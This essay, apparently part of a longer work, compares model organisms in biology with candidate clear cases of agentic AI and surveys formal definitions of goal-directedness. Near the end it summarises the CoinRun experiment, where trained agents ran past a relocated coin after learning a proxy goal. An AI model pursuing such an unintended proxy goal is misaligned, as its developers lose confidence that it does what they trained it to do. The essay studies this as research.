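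Biologists are still trying to write a single definition. In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues, who had worked on ENCODE, a large survey of the human genome, proposed that a gene is "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". This definition covers overlapping products and genes whose product is RNA, but it leaves out enhancers, and "coherent" and "functional" both need interpretation. Human cells copy a great deal of DNA into RNA that is never translated into protein, and biologists disagree about how much of that RNA does anything useful. They largely agree that people have about 20,000 genes for proteins, but their counts of genes for RNA differ by many thousands.

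## When a model organism turned out to be untypical

Biologists can go wrong with an untypical organism in two ways. They may learn what a word means from it and later find that their clear case was an oddity, as happened with "mutation". Or they may understand the word well enough but wrongly expect a finding to hold in another species, as when a drug that helps mice does nothing for patients. The first mistake can send a whole field looking for the wrong thing. The second usually does more limited damage, although a mistake about a drug may harm patients.

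### De Vries's evening primroses

In 1886 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries found a large patch of evening primroses, *Oenothera lamarckiana*, growing wild near Hilversum. A few plants looked so different from the rest that he took them for new species. He grew evening primroses by the thousand in Amsterdam. Most seedlings resembled their parents, but occasionally one differed in its leaves, stem and flowers together, and many of these new forms bred true. The same forms appeared repeatedly. One with brittle stems and a reddish tinge, *rubrinervis*, appeared 66 times among about 66,000 plants between 1890 and 1900.

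De Vries called such a jump a *mutation*, and argued in *Die Mutationstheorie* (1901–1903) that new species begin this way. He had helped rediscover Mendel's laws in 1900, but he thought mutation more important for the study of evolution, according to Campos and von Schwerin's collection *Making Mutations* (2010). In his theory, natural selection still removed the new species that could not compete, but he called it "only a sieve, and not a force of nature" (quoted in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"*).

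The primroses made an excellent shared example, because anyone could visit the garden and see the new forms beside the old one. Morgan visited in about 1900. Sturtevant (1959), in *Thomas Hunt Morgan*, recalls that the sharply distinct, true-breeding types greatly impressed Morgan, who disliked what seemed to be sterile speculation about natural selection. Morgan later said that the fly work began as an attempt to produce mutations. He tried heat, salts, sugars, acids, radium and X-rays. Radium and X-rays do cause mutations, but nobody yet had a good way to find them.

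De Vries took *O. lamarckiana* for an ordinary pure species. It is actually a hybrid that breeds true, which nobody would expect from Mendel's peas. An evening primrose has 14 chromosomes, seven from each parent. In most species, each chromosome pairs with its match from the other parent before an egg or pollen grain forms. The pairs then separate independently, so an egg receives a mixture. In many evening primroses, however, the chromosomes have swapped ends in the course of evolution and no longer match. The American botanist Ralph Cleland numbered the ends to show what follows, as a botany course on LON-CAPA explains. Suppose the chromosomes from one parent are

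1.2  3.4  5.6  7.8  9.10  11.12  13.14

and those from the other are

2.3  4.5  6.7  8.9  10.11  12.13  14.1

Matching ends pair, so chromosome 1.2 joins 2.3, which joins 3.4, and so on until 14.1 joins 1.2 and closes a ring. When the cell divides, neighbours in the ring move to opposite sides, so each egg or pollen grain gets one parent's whole set. In *O. lamarckiana* itself, twelve chromosomes form a ring and the other two pair normally. The German botanist Otto Renner had already inferred from breeding experiments that this species passes on most of its genes in two blocks, which he named *gaudens* and *velans*.

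Each block also carries a mutation that kills any seed with two copies of it. If the plant fertilises itself, this happens:

| Blocks in the seed | Share of seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *gaudens* and *gaudens* | 1/4 | Dies |
| *gaudens* and *velans* | 1/2 | Grows into a hybrid like its parent |
| *velans* and *velans* | 1/4 | Dies |

All the survivors are the same hybrid as their parent, so the plant looks like a pure species. This explanation predicts that half the seeds will be dead, and Renner found that about half were empty. *A photosynthesis operon in the chloroplast genome drives speciation in evening primroses* (2021) reports that in some other evening primroses the lethal factors act earlier, on the pollen or the egg, with the same result.

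Most of de Vries's mutations were by-products of this arrangement or changes in the number of chromosomes. Sometimes the two blocks exchange a piece, and a seedling gets two copies of a recessive gene variant whose effect was hidden in its ancestors. Sometimes the chromosomes separate unevenly and a seedling gets an extra one, as in the form called *lata*, which has 15 chromosomes instead of the usual 14. Anne Lutz reported in 1907 that the giant form *gigas* has 28, twice the usual number. Only a few of the new forms came from a change in a single gene.

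Botanists took more than twenty years to work this out. Reginald Ruggles Gates saw a ring of chromosomes in *rubrinervis* in 1908, but according to course notes from the Parrott Lab (2025), it was Cleland who explained the rings, in work that began in 1922. Meanwhile, a clue had come from Muller's stock of flies with notched, "beaded" wings, which bred almost perfectly true although every fly was a hybrid. Flies with two copies of the beaded mutation died, and so did flies with two copies of the partner chromosome, which carried a different lethal mutation. Occasionally, crossing-over separated a hidden trait from a nearby lethal mutation, and the trait could then suddenly appear in later generations, much like one of de Vries's mutations.

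Muller proposed in 1918 that evening primroses worked in the same way as his flies. Cobb (1921), who was analysing a related primrose, thought that nobody could yet judge how far the parallel went. Cleland's chromosome rings then explained why genes on different chromosomes stayed together, which Muller's flies could not explain.

### A new clear case of mutation

By then many geneticists had learned the word "mutation" from flies. Their clear cases were flies such as Morgan's white-eyed one, which had a change in a single gene. According to *Hermann J. Muller and the Induction of Genetic Mutations*, biologists were using "mutation" for many different things when Muller began, and he helped to narrow it to a heritable change in a specific gene. Komel (2023), in *Technology in scientific practice*, argues that scientists absorb such a concept by routinely using materials that earlier scientists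 used the concept to make. Someone who works with mutant flies every day comes to take for granted the idea of mutation that was used to create the stocks.

The new example could mislead people too. In the 1920s Muller used specially bred flies to show that X-rays cause mutations. In one test, a female carried a known lethal mutation on one X chromosome and had inherited the other X from an irradiated father. If the father's X had acquired a lethal mutation, none of her sons could survive, so Muller only had to look for bottles without males. But losing a piece of chromosome can also kill a fly, and Muller could not use this test to distinguish such a loss from a change within one gene. Lewis Stadler, who irradiated maize, came to think that many apparent gene mutations were really losses. Komel describes how other geneticists adopted the X-ray machine as a convenient way to make mutants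 while Muller's interpretation was still in dispute.

Luis Campos, in Campos and von Schwerin's collection, objects to the usual story that geneticists disproved de Vries's theory. He points out that researchers went on studying "chromosomal mutations" through the 1920s and 1930s and thought them important for evolution. De Vries took part in this work. Dulfer's *Die Erblichkeitserscheinungen der Oenothera Lamarckiana semigigas* recounts how, in 1923, he and Karel Boedijn sorted the primrose mutants into seven groups, one for each chromosome in a set, modelled on Morgan's work with flies. De Vries was also partly right about new species. Plants with doubled chromosomes, like *gigas*, often cannot produce fertile offspring with their parent species, and botanists now think that many plant species began with such a doubling.

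The primroses resembled Kripke's thoroughly mixed sample of gold. Geneticists kept the word "mutation", but they distinguished changes in genes from changes in chromosomes and stopped applying the word to plants that only had a new combination of old genes. Because of the mistake, botanists spent two decades on difficult work. The mistake also led to much of what they knew about chromosome changes, and it had led Morgan to look for mutations in flies.

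### Mendel's hawkweeds

Mendel had met a similar puzzle half a century earlier. Between 1866 and 1873, after publishing the pea results, he crossed hawkweeds, relatives of the dandelion. Each flower head contains many tiny florets, and to make a cross Mendel had to remove a floret's pollen-bearing parts before they ripened. Most of the seedlings still looked exactly like the mother plant. Mendel thought some pollen must have escaped, so he operated on younger and younger florets, and by 1869 he had strained his eyes badly. In hawkweeds like his, only about 2% of the seeds come from a cross. *Seeds of doubt* (Bicknell, Catanach and colleagues, 2016) estimates from this figure that he prepared more than 5,000 florets.

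When Mendel crossed two true-breeding peas, the hybrids all looked alike and their offspring varied. The hawkweed hybrids he did obtain, also from true-breeding parents, differed from one another, but each one's offspring looked just like it.

Most hawkweeds can set seed without fertilisation, a process called *apomixis*, and the seedlings are then clones of the mother. A hawkweed can therefore breed true even if it has two different versions of many genes. If its pollen fertilises another plant, or it produces one of its occasional sexual seeds, those versions separate as Mendel's laws predict, so the hybrids vary. Many of the hybrids inherit apomixis and clone themselves, so the ratios Mendel found in peas do not appear in the next generation.

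Mendel had little chance of guessing this. A botanist at Kew Gardens had described a solitary female plant from Australia that set seed without a male, but colleagues were sceptical. Alexander Braun then examined twelve other suspected cases and found no examples among them. Botanists confirmed apomixis in other plants only after Mendel's death, by studying how their embryos form. Even Bateson wrote about a "pea type" and a "hawkweed type" of inheritance before Carl Ostenfeld and Otto Rosenberg repeated Mendel's hawkweed crosses in the early 1900s and explained the results.

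Historians have usually described Mendel's years of work on hawkweeds as a failed attempt to confirm the pea ratios, but van Dijk and Ellis (2016), in *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics*, think this rests on a misreading of a letter he wrote to the botanist Carl Nägeli. In the letter, Mendel discusses testing the ratios in other plants. A new page then begins by naming hawkweeds among the plants chosen for further experiments, and van Dijk and Ellis suspect that a page between the two is missing. Mendel also mentions a hybrid of another plant that bred true, and suggests that hawkweed hybrids might too. By 1870 he had also found the pea pattern in maize and two garden flowers.

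This evidence makes it likely that Mendel chose hawkweeds partly because he expected their hybrids to breed true. But he had also expected the hybrids from one cross to look alike, and he admitted to Nägeli that he had been wrong. If van Dijk and Ellis are right, Mendel stayed confident in his pea results even though he spent years on hawkweeds and lost some of his eyesight to the work. Hawkweeds would have been a terrible starting point for genetics because they have no ratios to explain. Today, as Bicknell and colleagues point out, they are a good model for apomixis, which plant breeders would like to use to make hybrid crops that breed true.

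### What biologists could not learn from *E. coli* and yeast

Biologists can notice an untypical result quickly if they are studying many species. By 1909 they had seen under the microscope that the male has the unlike pair of sex chromosomes in several orders of insects. Breeding experiments with moths, canaries and chickens indicated that the female has it. Sturtevant recalls that these contradictory results each had enough support to seem general. Morgan's white-eyed flies helped to resolve the contradiction in 1910, because breeding and microscopy both indicated that the male has the unlike pair in the flies. Animals differ in which sex has it.

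By the 1960s molecular biologists were concentrating on far fewer species, above all *E. coli*. Jacques Monod often said that what was true of *E. coli* was true of the elephant. This was right about the genetic code, which is almost the same in both, but wrong about operons, which are groups of genes under one switch, like the lactose genes in *E. coli*. Animals and plants seldom group their genes this way. Most of their genes have their own switches, and distant enhancers affect many of these genes. Some animals do have operons. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, they contain about 15% of the genes, but the cell cuts the shared RNA copy into separate pieces before using it, which *E. coli* does not need to do.

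*E. coli* was also a poor guide to the layout of a gene. In 1964 Charles Yanofsky and colleagues showed that the order of mutations along one of its genes matched the order of the altered amino acids in the protein, so biologists pictured a gene as an unbroken stretch of DNA. But the nuclei of animal cells made very long RNA molecules, most of which never reached the part of the cell where proteins are made, and nobody knew why.

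The answer came in 1977 from adenovirus, which infects human cells and relies on their machinery. Phillip Sharp's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group at Cold Spring Harbor that included Richard Roberts and Louise Chow mixed the virus's DNA with finished RNA copied from it. RNA sticks to the DNA it matches, but under the electron microscope the researchers saw loops of DNA with no matching RNA. The cell had copied the whole stretch into RNA, then cut out some pieces and joined the rest. Other researchers soon found that chicken and rabbit genes also contain stretches that are cut from the RNA, and most human genes are now known to have them.

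For over a decade, biologists had thought that genes in general were unbroken, and during that time they could not make sense of the long RNA. The discovery also affected how people use *E. coli* to make human proteins. The bacterium cannot cut these pieces out, so they usually have to give it a version of the gene without them.

Budding yeast is much closer to people than *E. coli* is, but it is also unusual in some ways. Only about 5% of its genes are split. It also lacks *RNA interference*, a process in which a cell uses short pieces of RNA to find and silence matching genes. Biologists could not have discovered this process by studying budding yeast. The first hints came from petunias in 1990, when researchers added a pigment gene to deepen the purple and some of the flowers turned white. Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues identified the trigger, double-stranded RNA, in roundworms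 in 1998. Biologists then found the process in plants, flies, people and fission yeast.

Ines Drinnenberg and colleagues reported in 2009 that some close relatives of budding yeast do have RNA interference. When they gave budding yeast two genes from one of these relatives, the process worked again, so its ancestors had probably lost it. They later found a plausible reason for the loss. Many strains of yeast carry a virus that makes a toxin deadly to rival yeast, and RNA interference destroys the virus. Nobody can say exactly how much the lack of RNA interference held back yeast researchers, because the harm would have consisted of discoveries that they did not make and that people who worked on petunias and worms made instead.

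The *centromere* is the part of a chromosome to which the cell attaches the fibres that pull the two copies apart during division. Louise Clarke and John Carbon isolated one from budding yeast in 1980, and about 125 nucleotides turned out to be enough. In fission yeast a centromere takes up tens of thousands of nucleotides, and in people often millions. Changing a single nucleotide can disable a budding yeast centromere, whereas human chromosomes occasionally form a working centromere in a new place that has none of the usual sequence. Searching human DNA for a short sequence like budding yeast's would therefore have failed. Budding yeast was still a good guide to the protein that marks the centromere, because humans use a related version of it.

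### Mice and human inflammation

Medical researchers who use a mouse as a surrogate for patients can eventually compare the two directly, though they may still disagree about the result. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), Junhee Seok and colleagues studied gene activity in the blood of people with severe burns or injuries, and of volunteers who had received a bacterial toxin. They identified about 5,000 genes whose activity changed substantially in people and looked at the same genes in mice with comparable conditions.

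The changes in mice hardly predicted those in people, with an r² below 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. The r² between burned patients and injured patients was about 0.9.

Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa (2015) analysed the same data and gave their paper almost the opposite title, *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They looked only at genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species. More than three quarters of these had changed in the same direction, and the sizes of the changes were clearly correlated.

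Both results can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 genes respond in people and 30 of them also respond in mice, 26 in the same direction as in people. The other 70 barely change in mice, so about 35 of them will match the human direction by chance. Someone who starts from all 100 human genes finds agreement for about 61 (26 + 35), not much more than the 50 expected by chance. Someone who starts from the 30 shared genes finds agreement for 26, or 87%.

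Members of Seok's team objected that Takao and Miyakawa had left out the genes that respond in only one species, which show how the species differ. The criticism is fair, because a researcher who has only mice cannot select the shared genes without the human results. This is the extrapolator's circle again. But starting from the human list does not answer that researcher's question either, which is how many of the genes that respond in mice also respond in the same way in people. With the invented numbers, the answer is 26 out of 60, or 43%.

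The disagreement matters because, by Seok and colleagues' count, nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to dampen inflammation in critically ill patients had all failed. Differences between species are only one possible reason. Patients vary in age, illness and treatment, while the mice in such experiments are usually young, nearly identical genetically, and kept in unusually clean conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes efforts to expose laboratory mice to microbes again so that they are better stand-ins for patients.

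### Drugs that worked in mice

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and usually kills people within a few years. Researchers often test drugs on mice that carry many copies of a mutant human gene called *SOD1*. *Make mouse studies work* (Perrin, 2014) reported that the ALS Therapy Development Institute in Massachusetts had tried more than 100 potential drugs in these mice. Other laboratories had reported that many of these drugs slowed the disease in the same kind of mouse, but the institute found that none did. Eight of the drugs had also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of patients in total.

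The drugs did not help the mice either when someone tested them carefully, so these failures are little evidence of a difference between mice and people. Perrin describes several ways a useless drug can appear to work. Male mice fall ill earlier than females, so a treated group with more females will seem to do better. Littermates resemble one another, so putting a whole litter in one group can have a similar effect. Some mice die of causes unrelated to ALS. Mice can also lose copies of the mutant gene from one generation to the next, which makes their disease milder. With only a few animals in each group, any of these could look like an effect of the drug.

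Such mistakes harmed patients. The antibiotic minocycline had seemed promising in several mouse studies, but in a 412-person trial published in 2007, those who took it got worse faster than those who took a placebo.

The *SOD1* mouse is also a surrogate for the about 2% of people with ALS who have a mutation in that gene. It may be a better guide for these patients than for others. The drug tofersen, which reduces production of the SOD1 protein, lengthened the lives of mice and rats with the mutant gene. US regulators gave it accelerated approval in 2023 because it lowered a marker of nerve damage in patients' blood, although its main trial had not clearly shown that it slowed the disease.

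*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval for human applications* (Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Half of the treatments had reached a study in people and 40% had reached a randomised trial, but only 5% had been approved. Approval typically took about ten years, so some of the newer treatments may still be approved.

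Species differences may not be the main explanation for the other 95%. When Ineichen and colleagues compared animal and human studies of the same treatments, positive results in animals matched positive results in people 86% of the time. They suspect weaknesses in the design of both the animal studies and the early human trials. Researchers are more likely to see a benefit if they do not assign animals to groups at random, or if they know which animals got the drug when they judge the results. Small early trials in people can mislead researchers in the same way, and larger trials then show no benefit. Treatments may also fail because they have dangerous side effects or because their makers run out of money. The 86% may be too high, because poor design and publishing mainly positive results would make the animal and human results agree more often than they should.

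### How biologists found the mistakes

Comparing species often gave biologists the first sign that a model organism was untypical. They learned that yeast's centromeres were unusual by looking at other species, and that yeast had lost RNA interference by looking at its relatives. But a comparison alone did not always show which species was the exception. Mendel knew that peas and hawkweeds gave different results, but he couldn't tell which was the exception because nobody yet knew how hawkweeds made their seeds. Similarly, botanists could see that evening primroses behaved strangely long before Renner, Muller and Cleland explained why.

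Peas and evening primroses both support part of the argument for working out a theory early, because biologists went nearly forty years without understanding Mendel's plants and more than twenty without understanding de Vries's. But they corrected their mistake about one example by understanding another one better, not by first developing a general theory of heredity that exposed the problem. Muller got the idea of balanced lethal mutations from a stock of flies, and Cleland found the rings by looking at chromosomes.

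Drug researchers had a more direct check, because they eventually gave the drugs to patients. These trials reliably showed that a treatment had failed, but not why. In the ALS case, the institute found an important part of the answer only by repeating the mouse experiments, which it could have done before the human trials.

### Whether biologists study too few species

Some biologists think their colleagues make these mistakes more likely by concentrating on a handful of species. In 1995 the microbiologist Howard Gest criticised the habit of treating a few organisms as a "Rosetta stone" for the rest of biology. Bolker pointed out in the same year that people choose laboratory animals that develop quickly and reliably. Such animals may respond less to their surroundings than most animals do, so embryologists who study them could underestimate how much the environment affects development. According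 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ralf Sommer similarly complained that each established model organism is only one of many species in its group. He recommended studying its relatives as well, which is how Drinnenberg and colleagues found that yeast was untypical.

Publication counts give less cause for concern. Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen, whose results the encyclopedia summarises, found that the share of articles in the journal *Genetics* on species other than the standard model organisms fell sharply between 1960 and 2010. By 2010 these other species appeared in a quarter of the articles but accounted for three quarters of the variety of organisms, and the total number of species in the journal had risen slightly. A study of 817,239 publications across biology found that the share using the standard model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. But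 according to the encyclopedia, overall figures like these do not answer the critics, who mostly worry about particular fields, such as the evolution of development.

Defenders of model organisms reply that basic mechanisms are often conserved. The human gene that rescued Lee and Nurse's yeast is a striking example, but it could have been luck. Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues (2015) tested 414 genes that yeast needs to survive, replacing them one at a time with their human counterparts. The yeast survived in 47% of cases.

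Both sides can use that figure, since slightly more than half of the human genes failed. Genes that work in the same process tended to succeed or fail together, and this pattern predicted the outcome better than the similarity between the yeast and human sequences did. If most of the genes in a process have succeeded, a biologist has good reason to expect that the next one will too.

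## Whether agentic AI has clear central cases

AI researchers have proposed a model organism before. In the mid-1960s, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod was using a Moscow physics institute's computer to play chess by telegraph against a program at Stanford University. Physicists complained that a mere game was using up their computer time, and Kronrod apparently answered that chess was the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended the comparison in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989). He imagined someone telling Morgan in 1910 to work on elephants because they are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have replied that flies breed quickly and are easy to keep. Chess was also cheap and convenient to work on, with exact rules and a clear result.

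### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

Chess also seemed to be a clear case of thinking. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote that a machine that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how researchers came to study something much narrower than thinking.

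A chess game lasts about 42 moves a side, with about 38 legal choices each time, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. Shannon described two ways to shorten the search. A program could look only a few moves ahead, or it could pick the promising moves, as people do, and follow those further. Shannon preferred the second method but worked out only the first in detail. The first method uses a procedure called *minimax*. Suppose White has two possible moves. After one of them, Black can choose between positions that the program scores at +3 and −5 for White. After the other, Black can choose between +1 and 0. Black will pick the lower score each time, so the moves are worth −5 and 0, and White should play the second.

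Minimax was easy to program, and it played better as computers got faster. Chess already had tournaments and numerical ratings, so everyone could see the improvement. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost gave up on the selective method. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Human players rely on recognising patterns and seldom look more than a move or two ahead, so Deep Blue's victory explained little about how they play.

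A month later McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Programmers had abandoned methods that harder problems require, such as dividing a position into parts and thinking about each separately, as people do. McCarthy expected people to play almost as well on a board four times as wide, where the programs of the time could not have searched deeply.

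A chess endgame that McCarthy discussed in 1989 shows what researchers could have studied instead. White's king can go around a chain of pawns and capture one of them. A person can see that Black's king must stay on one of eight squares to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen, so Black's exact moves hardly matter. The programs at that year's world championship also solved the problem, in three to twenty seconds, but by searching through the moves.

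Neither McCarthy nor Ensmenger blames chess itself. McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programmers would need better ideas. Kasparov later argued that chess was still useful as a "laboratory of cognition", citing AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero beat the leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

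Fly geneticists learned something about genes from each cross, whereas a chess tournament mainly showed which program was stronger. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake by choosing a few agents to study and then mostly measuring how many tasks the agents complete. Chess also did not last as a clear case of thinking. In 1996, after Deep Blue won one game in a match it lost to Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that playing chess does not require thought after all, the second of Shannon's possibilities. People who now call a coding assistant an agent might change their minds in the same way once they understand how it works.

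### Five candidates

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It keeps the temperature fairly steady even if someone opens a window, which is the best reason to say that it has a goal. The best reason to say it doesn't is that one simple rule describes everything it does.

A swimming *E. coli* is a little more complicated. It swims forward for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It also compares the concentration of certain chemicals with the level a few seconds earlier and tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. But Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that biologists have explained such behaviour in bacteria without supposing that they have intentions or represent their goals.

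A strong Go program is a much clearer case. It chooses among up to 361 moves, and it usually wins whatever its opponent does. Almost anyone could predict the result of the game, even though few people could predict the program's next move. The doubt comes from how narrow its goal is. It does nothing to win except choose moves, and it would do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it while it was ahead.

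Developers can also train a neural network to play a video game by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The trained network may then run, jump and dodge through levels that were not in its training. Its goal may seem obvious because its developers chose the reward. But developers usually stop training the network before they use it, so it cannot learn from later mistakes.

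A coding assistant built on a language model is the most flexible of the five. It can accept a goal in plain English, keep trying when a step fails, and switch goals when the user types a new request. People disagree about whether the goal is the assistant's or only the user's, and about what counts as the agent.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks which way of predicting a system works best. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what it will do from its construction and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. The intentional stance is little help with a falling stone, because supposing that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola.

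*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates whether a system is better described as a device or an agent. A system is a *device* if the best description of it lists its response to each input, and an *agent* if the best description gives a goal that it pursues. Dennett had called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and the paper explains that the thermostat's two descriptions are about equally simple. For a Go-playing network, a full list of responses would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is very short.

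They tested the calculation on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it. An agent tried to reach one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, the calculation gave these results:

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device.
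- When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent.
- When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the odds were almost 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent. The balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route was unlikely to be a simple reaction.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The evidence was overwhelming that the triangle was a device if the calculation assumed a single fixed goal, and that it was an agent if the calculation allowed the goal to change. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions. The method is therefore a poor way to settle an argument between people who start from different assumptions.

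### Systems that would adapt

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without referring to an observer. An *optimising system* is a part of the world that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many different starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. A heated room with a thermostat and a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl both fit this definition. Flint calls a system *redirectable* if a small change can give it a new target. The room is redirectable because people can turn the thermostat's dial, whereas the ball and bowl have no similar control.

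Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this does not distinguish the agent from its surroundings. They also think Orseau and colleagues focus too much on what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it is not there in order to stop the water, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects.

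Their example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is usually on the right, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it does best by heading right. If experimenters start usually putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will head left. If they instead make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, it will head left to end up on the right. An experimenter can test whether the mouse adapts in these ways by changing one thing at a time, much as Jacob and Monod did with their bacteria.

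People pass this test easily because someone can tell them what has changed. A thermostat fails it, because if an electrician rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The finished network cannot adapt, but training would have produced a different network for a different game. An individual *E. coli* would probably fail too, although natural selection might eventually produce bacteria that swam the other way.

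A coding assistant adapts to changes better than a game-playing network. If someone renames the command that runs the tests, the assistant can read the error message, find the new name and carry on without retraining. Like the mouse, it can adapt only if it is able to discover the change.

### A number for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' method gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that this answer can depend on how a researcher draws the causal diagram. They prefer to measure the degree to which a system pursues a possible goal, such as getting some cheese. Their measure is how much better someone could predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues this goal, more or less competently, than by guessing at random.

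Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right, and heads for the cheese with probability *p*. The best goal-based prediction also gives the correct direction a probability of *p*, while a random guess gives each direction a half. The average advantage of the goal-based prediction is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

The result is in *nats*, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. For a mouse that heads for the cheese 90% of the time, this is

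0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

A mouse that chooses its direction by coin flip scores 0, one that heads toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that heads away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37, the same as one that heads toward it 90% of the time, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

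The score measures how much evidence there is of a goal, and longer tasks leave room for more evidence. With 38 legal moves at each turn, a chess player can score at most ln 38, or 3.6 nats, per move, or about 153 nats over 42 moves. A thermostat that chooses correctly between on and off 300 times scores about 208 nats. This higher score doesn't show that the thermostat is more of an agent, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing systems on the same task.

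A system's goal-directedness score also depends on which possible goals researchers consider. Anything that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Researchers have to choose some effect of the text instead, such as whether a program works.

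### How the candidates compare

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat and the Go-playing network, and Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and networks trained by reinforcement learning. The other entries in this table come from applying the definitions to cases their proposers may not have considered.

| System | Does a goal describe it more simply? (Dennett, Orseau) | Does it reach a target from many starting points? (Flint) | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton) | How well does a goal predict its choices? (MacDermott) |
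|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Yes, together with the heater and room | No, unless its designers count as part of the system | Almost perfectly, but each choice is a simple one |
| Swimming *E. coli* | Borderline | Roughly, where there is a trail of food to follow | Probably not, unless its evolution counts | Slightly better than chance at each tumble |
| Go-playing network | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | No, unless its training counts | Very well |
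| Video-game player | Yes | Yes, on levels like those in its training | No, unless its training counts | Very well, but several goals may predict equally well |
| Coding assistant | Usually | Often, on tasks within its ability | Often, if it can discover the change | It depends on which effect of its work is chosen |

The coding assistant is the best candidate for a clear case, although its entries have the most qualifications. No single criterion is enough. For example, most people would call the Go-playing network a better example of an agent than a thermostat, but both fail Kenton and colleagues' test for the same reason. The list could usefully include a thermostat as a borderline case and a rock as a clear non-agent.

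### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is normally at the far right of the level. The researchers trained networks by reinforcement learning until they played well, then put the coin in other places.

The networks still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level. They had learned something like "get to the end", and nobody could have discovered this by watching them in training, because the coin was always at the end. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the networks made this mistake much less often.

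Any measure that used only the training levels would have given both goals the same high score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help distinguish a system's real goal from one that only fits its past behaviour.

Their own experiment has a similar result. They computed the best way for a program to cross a small grid to a rewarded area while avoiding a cliff. When the reward was on one square, the program's behaviour scored 37.8 nats for the intended goal. When they enlarged the rewarded area to four squares, the score fell to 18.9, because reaching a larger area is easier and so is weaker evidence of a goal. But the program still headed for the nearest rewarded squares. They then searched for the goal that best fitted its behaviour and found one that scored about 35 nats, nearly twice the score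 of the goal it was built to achieve.

### Goals in language models

Unlike a CoinRun network, which only plays one game, a language model can be asked what it is trying to do. Its answer may be wrong, so researchers have looked for evidence in its behaviour and internal activity.

Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), tried to distinguish a model's abilities from how fully it uses them. They tested each model on the parts of a task and used the results to estimate how well it should do on the whole. Most models did worse than estimated, even when the instructions urged them to try hard. A model can therefore fail because it pursues its goal inconsistently, not only because the task is too difficult. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

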